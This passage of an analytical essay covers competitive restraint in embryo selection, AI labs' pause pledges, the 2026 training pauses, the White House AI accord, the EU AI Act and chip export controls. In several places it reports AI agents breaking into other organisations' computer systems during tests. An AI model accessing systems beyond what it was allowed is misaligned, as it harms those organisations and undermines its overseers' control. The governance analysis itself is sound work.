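An average gain is also a poor guide to how one child will turn out. If Nucleus's figures are right, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen embryos would be the more intelligent about 64 per cent of the time. In September the National Advertising Division, an industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that it could identify the smartest embryo. The company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, which represents fertility doctors, concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening at all, but neither body can forbid the practice.

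### Crossing borders

Britain allows clinics to test embryos only for conditions that its regulator has approved. The list now has more than 600 conditions and does not include intelligence. In December 2025 the *Guardian* reported that British couples were using data-protection law to obtain their embryos' genetic data from clinics, then sending the files to Herasight in the United States for scoring. British clinics are not allowed to choose an embryo based on such a score, but they have little way of knowing why a couple prefers one healthy embryo to another.

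Patients have also travelled for procedures that their own countries forbid. Couples from Britain, China and Australia have gone to American clinics to choose the sex of a child. In 2016 the New York doctor John Zhang helped a Jordanian couple have a baby using healthy mitochondria (the parts of a cell that produce energy) from a donor's egg. The US spending clause covers this technique because a girl would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her children, so Zhang transferred the embryo in Mexico. After the child was born, the FDA told him to stop marketing the procedure.

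The lawyer and bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" next, and Tsutomu Sawai of Hiroshima University has called for international coordination for the same reason. Governments can stop embryos, eggs and sperm at the border, as Oman does unless a supervising committee gives permission. They can also punish their own citizens for what they do abroad, as Italy has done with surrogacy since 2024. Neither measure would do much about selection, because couples can send data over the internet and the parents might have produced a selected child's genome by chance. An edited child might carry a recognisable change that neither parent has, but someone would have to suspect the family and test the child and both parents. The penalty would also fall on people raising a child who had done nothing wrong.

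### Would states race to enhance their people?

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that if scientists knew the effects of nearly all the common genetic variants, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of a hundred about 19. They expected the effects on society over fifty years to be significant but probably not drastic. Gains might be much larger if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells, because they could then breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory, selecting the best each time, before starting any pregnancy. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that once some countries showed results, others would face strong pressure to follow or risk falling behind economically and militarily.

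That would be a prisoners' dilemma, but the benefits would arrive slowly. Suppose a government paid for selection in a tenth of all births and each selected child gained 7 IQ points. The average for each year's births would rise by 0.7 points. After thirty years, selected people aged 20 or more would make up about 2% of the workforce, a fifth of their eventual share, and average intelligence across the whole workforce would have risen by less than 0.2 points.

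Bostrom's argument is more persuasive for exceptional ability. If selection raised average IQ by 7 points without changing the spread, selected children would be about four times as likely as others to have an IQ above 145. In the same example, the number of such children born each year would rise by about a third. That might attract a government that thought a few outstanding scientists determined who won wars or led industries. It would still have to wait two decades, and persuade many women who could conceive naturally to undergo hormone injections and surgery to collect their eggs.

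Governments have quicker alternatives. A large 2018 review found that an extra year of schooling raises IQ by 1 to 5 points, and a country can also attract talented immigrants. Voters may also object. In 1984 Singapore gave the children of mothers with degrees priority in school admissions to encourage educated women to have more children, but withdrew the scheme the next year after it proved unpopular.

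No government is publicly known to have started an enhancement programme. In 2013 some Western media wrongly reported that BGI, a Chinese genetics company, was engineering genius babies. BGI was studying the DNA of highly intelligent volunteers to find genes linked to intelligence. If the parties are in an assurance game, a false report of this kind could start a race that nobody wants. This one did not, and China later imprisoned He Jiankui and made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Japan has also outlawed pregnancies with edited embryos, and its law covers embryos made from eggs and sperm derived from stem cells, the technology that could make possible the larger gains Shulman and Bostrom describe.

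### Twenty years to respond

Restraint between states should be easier to maintain because edited or selected children take so long to reach adulthood. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, a benefit that begins in twenty years is worth about an eighth as much as one that begins today, and few political leaders expect to hold office that long. A rival that noticed a national programme five years after the first births would have about fifteen years to respond before any of the children started work. It could copy the programme and remain five years behind, which is unlikely to be decisive. A programme large enough to matter would also be hard to keep secret, since it would involve thousands of families and clinics. In AI, the time to respond may be much shorter.

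The same delay makes gradual change easier to ignore. No single birth threatens another country, so no government has an obvious moment to object. Evidence of harm also arrives late. ISCT wants safety data from several generations of primates before anyone tries editing in people, and even macaques take about four years to mature. If a clinic began sooner, some side effects might appear only in middle age or in the next generation, by which time thousands of people might already carry the change.

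Embryo selection in the United States has moved toward enhancement without the federal government having to decide that this was acceptable, because no law prohibited it. Clinics first tested embryos for severe single-gene diseases, then for the risk of common illnesses, and in 2025 Nucleus advertised in the New York subway with the line "IQ is 50% genetic". According to Freedom Bunker, the transit authority rejected two other lines, "Have a girl" and "Have a boy", although American parents can legally choose either. Embryo editing is banned, but only through a clause that Congress must renew every year, and Congress could end the ban by leaving the clause out.

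The long delay restrains parents and companies much less than it restrains governments. Parents want a healthy or gifted child for its own sake and do not care whether another country falls behind. A company collects its fee during the IVF cycle, long before anyone can tell whether its prediction was right. Both get their reward early, and any penalty must come from national law. That law can still stop most edited pregnancies because they require a skilled clinic, which can lose its licence. It has already lost much of its power to control embryo selection, which requires only an ordinary IVF cycle and a data file.

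## AI developers' promises to pause

Companies that develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have also made promises that do not bind their competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in September 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its technology. In February 2026 it made most of that promise depend on what its competitors were doing.

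### The promise of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. It placed the models of the time, including its own Claude 2, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each level required stronger protection against theft and misuse than the one below.

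The company would "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for their level. Scaling meant making models more capable, through more computing power or better algorithms.

Anthropic also said it would test a model for dangerous abilities each time the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and every three months to catch other improvements. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while a model would still need six times as much computing power to reach the danger level. If a model triggered the warning before the next level's protections were ready, the company would stop training until it had either put them in place or shown that the test was too cautious. If a model had already passed the danger level, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make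 up a trained model) and consider deleting them. It promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that danger from other companies' language models would not make the same danger acceptable in its own, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom". It made one exception, saying it might loosen its rules after consulting governments if, for example, a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, also from 2023, called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of a policy that the company was adopting unilaterally.

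Anthropic could rewrite its promise. Its board had to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission. The company had to publish the change before it took effect, but nobody outside could veto it. Some readers doubted from the start that the policy strictly required a pause. The early lapses were small. Anthropic (2026) lists several from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late, after which the company lengthened the interval between tests to six months. The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

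### The revision of 2026

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will promote the industry-wide measures but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The duty to delay moved to an appendix about competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic does not say how many months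 make a lead significant, and it decides for itself whether it has one.

Anthropic also promised to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk. It would then wait until its own safeguards were at least as good. Neither promise applies if competitors are as advanced as Anthropic and one of them is careless. The temptation to continue is greatest in that situation, and in 2023 the company had promised to stop even then.

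Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The same fear of being left behind drives both games described at the start. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the unconditional promise before competition had forced it to choose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also identifies this collective action problem as the company's main justification.

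The thresholds had also become harder to apply. Two weeks before the revision, Anthropic had decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming more difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. A company cannot easily keep a promise to stop at a threshold if its own staff are unsure where that threshold is, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company has kept it.

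The news site Firstpost wrote that Anthropic had weakened one of its cornerstone safety pledges. The appendix partly supports that criticism, because a company can nearly always name a competitor that is close behind. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so competitors can't rely on the clarification as a commitment to pause.

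Anthropic did take on new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. These duties make a decision to continue rather than pause more visible than it was under the 2023 policy. The new policy has less depth, in Downs and colleagues' terms, so Anthropic is more likely to keep it.

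### How a careless competitor can loosen the rules for others

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had added a different condition to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The company could lower the safeguards it requires if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI classes a model's dangerous abilities as High if they could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and as Critical if they could open unprecedented ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that if another developer released such a system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

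OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously what the other developer had done. It could then loosen its rules only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it told the public, and its safeguards remained more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

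OpenAI can therefore relax its rules if a competitor is careless, whereas Anthropic can do so if a competitor is merely fast. Suppose a newcomer catches up with both and releases a powerful model with weak safeguards. Anthropic no longer has to delay, because it has lost its lead. If OpenAI's safeguards have a strength of 10, for example, and the newcomer's a strength of 3, OpenAI may go down to 4. Any other company with the same clause may do the same, so the least careful developer determines how far all of them may weaken their safeguards.

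OpenAI's condition about overall risk would limit how far safeguards fall, but each company applies such a test only to itself. For example, the newcomer's model might create a 10 per cent chance of a disaster each year. Each further company that loosened its safeguards might then add only 1 percentage point, because most criminals would use the newcomer's model anyway. Four companies could each conclude that their own contribution was not meaningful, but together they would raise the risk to 14 per cent.

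The countries that attached declarations to the Geneva Protocol also made their promises conditional, but they threatened to retaliate with gas against the first country to use it. When OpenAI weakens its safeguards, most of the harm falls on the rest of the world, and a careless AI developer suffers no more than anyone else. That developer also faces nothing like the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions.

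Conditional promises can also raise standards. Anthropic, for example, has promised to match its competitors' safeguards, but this requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of supplying that evidence, all five would supply it only about a third of the time.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies did stop some work in 2026. Most of the stoppages followed cases of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, accessing computer systems without permission.

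In August OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, namely the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

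OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and much of the internal use of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said it had used the time to fix weaknesses and cut off internet access. It also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September because of its researchers' safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

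Anthropic announced the longest delay on 30 November, having put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a vast body of data. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to better protect its model weights and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches human values and intentions. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers could still use its existing models.

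Anthropic's written policy probably did not require this delay. Amodei said American developers were rarely more than a few months apart, so the company could have argued that it had no significant lead. Anthropic's 2023 promise might have required a pause in the same circumstances, but the company had replaced it by then.

Outsiders have had to take much of OpenAI's account on trust. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards in use. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the fixes by late October, three weeks after training resumed.

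### What the pauses cost

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" and wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company leads its nearest American competitor by three months, six weeks would use up nearly half of that lead, and OpenAI's 11 days about an eighth. Six weeks would use up 12 to 23 per cent of a 6- to 12-month lead over a Chinese developer.

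These figures probably overstate the loss. Researchers can do other useful work while a training run waits, and the company still earns money from the models it has already released. The staff transfer may matter more than the dates, since it could slow work on new models well after January. One commenter on the LessWrong post similarly wrote that the delay was only one of several costly steps.

The companies paused despite competition partly because the pauses were short and served their own interests. A developer whose agents break into other organisations' computers may lose customers and face lawsuits. By October the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers and enforces competition law, was investigating several AI companies. Better security also protects a developer's lead, because a competitor that steals a model's weights catches up immediately. For a few weeks,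 at least, stopping may have been worth more to these companies than continuing as before, whatever their competitors did.

In August Meta, a competitor, disclosed that its Muse AI had hacked another company during a test, and in September Google, another competitor, disclosed that its Gemini AI had hacked into three companies in May. A company loses less by pausing when its competitors are also reviewing their security.

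Anthropic could also afford to wait. In November it had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market flotation on record. Its shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before it announced the delay, so the sale's success is not evidence that investors approved of the delay.

None of these pauses lasted longer than the developer's lead over its competitors. A company three months ahead that stops for six weeks is still ahead when it resumes, but if it stopped for six months while its competitors carried on, it would come back three months behind. If the next generation of safeguards took a year to build, any developer that paused alone to wait for them would lose its lead. The biologists' pause of 1974 largely avoided this problem because its organisers asked the whole field to stop.

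### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026, employees of AI companies argued for a collective slowdown in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Dario Amodei took up their argument on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, wrote that "Dario is right".

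The evaluators would work inside a company with "employee-like access" and judge its safety practices independently. They could shorten the response delay, because competitors could learn that a company had broken its promise without waiting for a leak or an accident. They might also ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, because a company that will not show its research to a competitor might show it to an outsider who reports only whether the company is complying. Competitors would have to trust the evaluators, who would need enough access to confirm that a company had fixed its faults.

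Letting evaluators in does not oblige a company to slow down. Competitors could bind themselves to do so by agreeing to hold back their products, but such an agreement may break competition law, so they would probably need the government's permission.

Three days after the essay, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. He argued that each company can decide for itself when to wait. The pauses of 2026 support his argument for short delays, but not for delays longer than a company's lead over its competitors, which are the reason for companies to act together.

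President Trump also declined to slow the industry down. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an administration that wants to promote American development and has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. Trump prefers what he calls "tremendous self-policing". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. That suspicion is reasonable, since a large developer can pay for tests and evaluators more easily than a small one. But a company that wanted only to protect its position would have little reason to delay its own next model.

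Amodei also opposes a complete stop and wants AI development to continue more slowly. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing it "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build the technology first. His position leaves open how much the United States could slow down without an agreement with China.

The November essay also proposed legislation. Ortutay lists risk assessments for commercial models, compulsory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and embedded evaluators. The government would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This would make something like Anthropic's 2023 promise a duty under American law for every developer. A company that paused would no longer fall behind careless American competitors,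 which would remove much of Anthropic's reason for abandoning the promise. The company could still fall behind foreign competitors.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors what its models can do, and their alignment, during training and deployment. The areas to watch include hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to computer systems.
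2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the auditors' reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a model or slow down.

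Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force or penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. It does not name the auditors or specify what they must test, and each company hires its own. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, under a headline about a "giant loophole". Her firm sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the problem is real. A company can choose a lenient auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. The evaluators in Amodei's November proposal would work under legislation, which could limit companies' choice of auditor.

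The companies' promises may still have some legal effect. The FTC's investigation concerns unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that claimed to have passed an audit that never took place might be guilty of deception, though the commission would first have to discover the false claim. Some companies also have binding duties elsewhere. OpenAI has written a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

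On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so the report is due around the beginning of February 2027. The force is also considering whether AI companies could be liable for harm under existing laws. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

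Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December and set the first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for introducing its controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

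## The European Union's AI Act: regulating ahead of rivals

The European Union went further than the White House accord by making some duties on AI developers compulsory. Its AI Act came into force in August 2024 and applies to companies from any country that supply AI in the EU's 27 member states. Few of the leading developers are European, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the bloc as "a distant third" behind the United States and China. The EU is therefore mostly regulating other countries' companies. The Act is a partial restraint because it exempts AI for military purposes and does little to limit what those companies build and use outside Europe.

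### What access to Europe is worth

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's ability to change how companies behave worldwide without other governments' consent. The EU has about 450 million consumers, and few large companies want to lose them. A company that has to follow a rule in Europe may follow it everywhere, because making one product is often cheaper than making two. After the EU required new phones to have a USB-C charging port, Apple put one in iPhones worldwide. Software is much easier than hardware to vary by country, and when another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple allowed them in Europe but not in the United States.

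A company can respond to a European rule by following it worldwide, following it only in Europe, or leaving the European market. It chooses the option with the lowest yearly cost. The cost of following the rule only in Europe includes the expense of keeping a separate product, and the cost of leaving is the profit the company would have made in Europe.

A company can also release a product later in Europe than elsewhere. Suppose it earns €10 billion a year, €2 billion of it in Europe, and a rule would delay its new model by three months. Holding the model back only in Europe would cost at most €0.5 billion, while holding it back everywhere could cost €2.5 billion and drive customers to faster competitors. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but to EU users only in July, and in 2024 Meta withheld models that could interpret images from release in the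 EU. European data-protection rules were the main obstacle in both cases, but companies can respond to the AI Act in the same way. A later European release does not protect Europeans if someone elsewhere uses the model to attack European computers.

The Brussels effect is also weak against a developer that earns nothing in Europe. Several Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. It may also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European assets.

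### Duties on general-purpose models

The Brussels effect should be strongest for duties that concern the model itself. A developer normally trains one model and sells it in many countries, so a risk assessment or better protection of the weights serves all its customers.

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, hacking and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). They must report serious incidents as well. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For models on the market before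 August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply, as EUbusiness notes.

The Commission could not penalise anyone for the first year, but since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, require safeguards, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if its turnover is below €500 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The Commission can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, but its publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the Commission's "first tool of choice".

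How well the fine deters a company depends on how likely the company thinks it is to be fined. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion. If neglecting its duties saved it €300 million, the fine would deter it only if it put the chance of paying the maximum above 20 per cent. A ban from the European market would hurt it far more, costing it €10 billion a year in sales if a fifth of its turnover came from Europe. But European customers would lose the product too, and they have few local substitutes, whereas parties to the Montreal Protocol could replace banned imports by buying from each other.

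### Who signed the code

To help developers comply, 13 independent experts drew up a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show some other way that it complies with the Act. Companies cannot change these legal duties as they can their own promises to pause.

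| Developer | Position on the code |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed all three chapters |
| xAI | Signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Meta | Refused |
| Chinese developers | None on the Commission's list |

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, fewer than the 26 companies that Euronews (2025) reported at the start. But none of the large developers had left. Signing offers less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

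Meta's Joel Kaplan objected that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. xAI criticised the chapters it rejected as "overreach", TechInformed reported. Meta lost some convenience by refusing to sign the code but must still comply with the Act. xAI accepted the chapter that matters most for catastrophic risk.

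The long list of signatories is weak evidence that the code changed much. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety policies, and the code lets each company propose its own acceptable level of risk, subject to the AI Office's judgement. For these companies, the code may be fairly shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows that the law can make a company write down its procedures, but it doesn't show that OpenAI now builds models differently.

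### The postponed duties on high-risk uses

The Act also regulates uses of AI that could seriously harm individuals, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or helps control medical devices. Suppliers of these high-risk systems must meet standards for data quality, documentation, human oversight and reliability. These duties were to begin in August 2026 for most stand-alone systems and in August 2027 for those built into products that already had their own safety rules.

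In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, for which its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) gives mainly practical reasons. The technical standards for complying with the Act were not ready, and some governments had not named the authorities or inspection bodies it required. Companies would have had to guess how to comply and might have had to redo the work. The Commission estimated that the whole package of amendments would save businesses, governments and citizens between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs.

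Competition with other countries was the more political reason. In July 2025, more than 40 large European companies had sent a "Stop the Clock" letter asking for a two-year pause, arguing that complicated rules threatened Europe's place in the global AI race. When member states' governments approved the delay in June 2026, Marilena Raouna, a Cypriot minister, called it "another decisive step towards a more competitive European Union", according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have begun.

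The duties will now apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Commission had wanted them to start once standards or other support were available, and no later than these dates. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty and mean they gain nothing if work on standards is slow.

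Missing standards are a stronger argument for the delay than cost. The estimated savings are less than €1 per EU resident, and some of them come from changes other than the delay. The Commission published no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no alternatives worth comparing. That is hard to accept, since it could have postponed only the duties that depended on standards. The EU's data-protection authorities suggested a similar approach in a joint opinion of January 2026, asking legislators to consider keeping some transparency duties on the original schedule. They accepted that there were practical difficulties but worried about people's rights during the delay, and asked legislators to keep it short.

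The later start also gives suppliers 16 more months to sell stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, that may never have to meet the new standards. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must eventually make theirs comply.

### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models just as it had reason to use them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. More than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models took part. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations, also during testing.

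The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

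On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall view. She told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. The reporting duty is of limited use for incidents that a company has not noticed.

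In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not announced a fine or ordered either company to withdraw a model. Even if proceedings begin on that schedule, they will start five or six months after the companies disclosed the incidents, and any fine will take longer. American developers are so closely matched that a careless company could overtake a careful one before facing a penalty.

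The companies may also argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some lawyers think this exemption applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest getting around it by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the exemption covers such tests, the Act restrains the sale of advanced models but does little to restrain their development, even though agents can break into other companies' computers before the model is sold.

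The AI Office is also small for its task. In spring 2026, Agence Europe reported that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, and it has since gained 38 posts. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if all the new posts were for safety, the office would have 78 safety staff, fewer than half that number. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, which would make it less dependent on what developers report.

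American retaliation may be a greater obstacle than staffing. In July, after the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, also quotes Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI, who expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years". The Google fine shows the Commission will sometimes penalise an American company despite such threats, but a company that expects its government to protect it will worry less about the maximum fine.

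According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Common rules would reduce the advantage of releasing a model outside the EU first.

### Erosion in one part of the law

The EU has not weakened its rules for general-purpose models so far. The Commission's powers took effect on schedule despite American criticism and the companies' request for a pause, and it used them within a month. It has not yet shown that it will impose a penalty.

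The postponement of the high-risk duties was partly an orderly adjustment. Legislators kept the duties, set fixed dates for them, and used the same amendments to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The reasons for the delay also fit Chayes and Chayes's account of non-compliance. But the EU had caused much of the problem. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish their work by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Member states were late in naming their authorities. The delay helped the companies that had lobbied for it, and some of the protection lost in the meantime will not be restored when the duties begin.

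Another possible explanation is that the two sets of duties fall on different companies. The high-risk duties apply to many European manufacturers, banks and software companies, whereas the strictest duties on general-purpose models apply mainly to American and Chinese developers. European governments may find it easier to be firm with foreign companies than with their own. A simpler explanation for the timing is that the code for general-purpose models was ready before those duties began, whereas the high-risk standards were not ready. The next deadline, in December 2027, will help to distinguish between these explanations. If the standards are ready by then and legislators postpone the high-risk duties again, missing standards will not explain the delay.

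## AI chip export controls: restraining a rival without its consent

The United States has influence over Chinese AI developers because they want chips that American companies design and American allies manufacture, much as the EU has influence over foreign developers because they want its customers. Export controls use that dependence to slow a rival without its agreement. China therefore has no commitment to break, and the enforcement problem is getting sellers to comply. Washington has to make its own companies turn away Chinese customers, and persuade or compel foreign companies to do the same.

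### Who can withhold what

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can supply each stage of making them.

| Place | What its companies or government can withhold |
|---|---|
| United States | Nvidia's and AMD's chips, design software, some chipmaking tools |
| Taiwan | TSMC's factories, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips |
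| Netherlands | ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
| Japan | Chipmaking tools and specialised chemicals |
| China | Gallium, germanium, rare earths |

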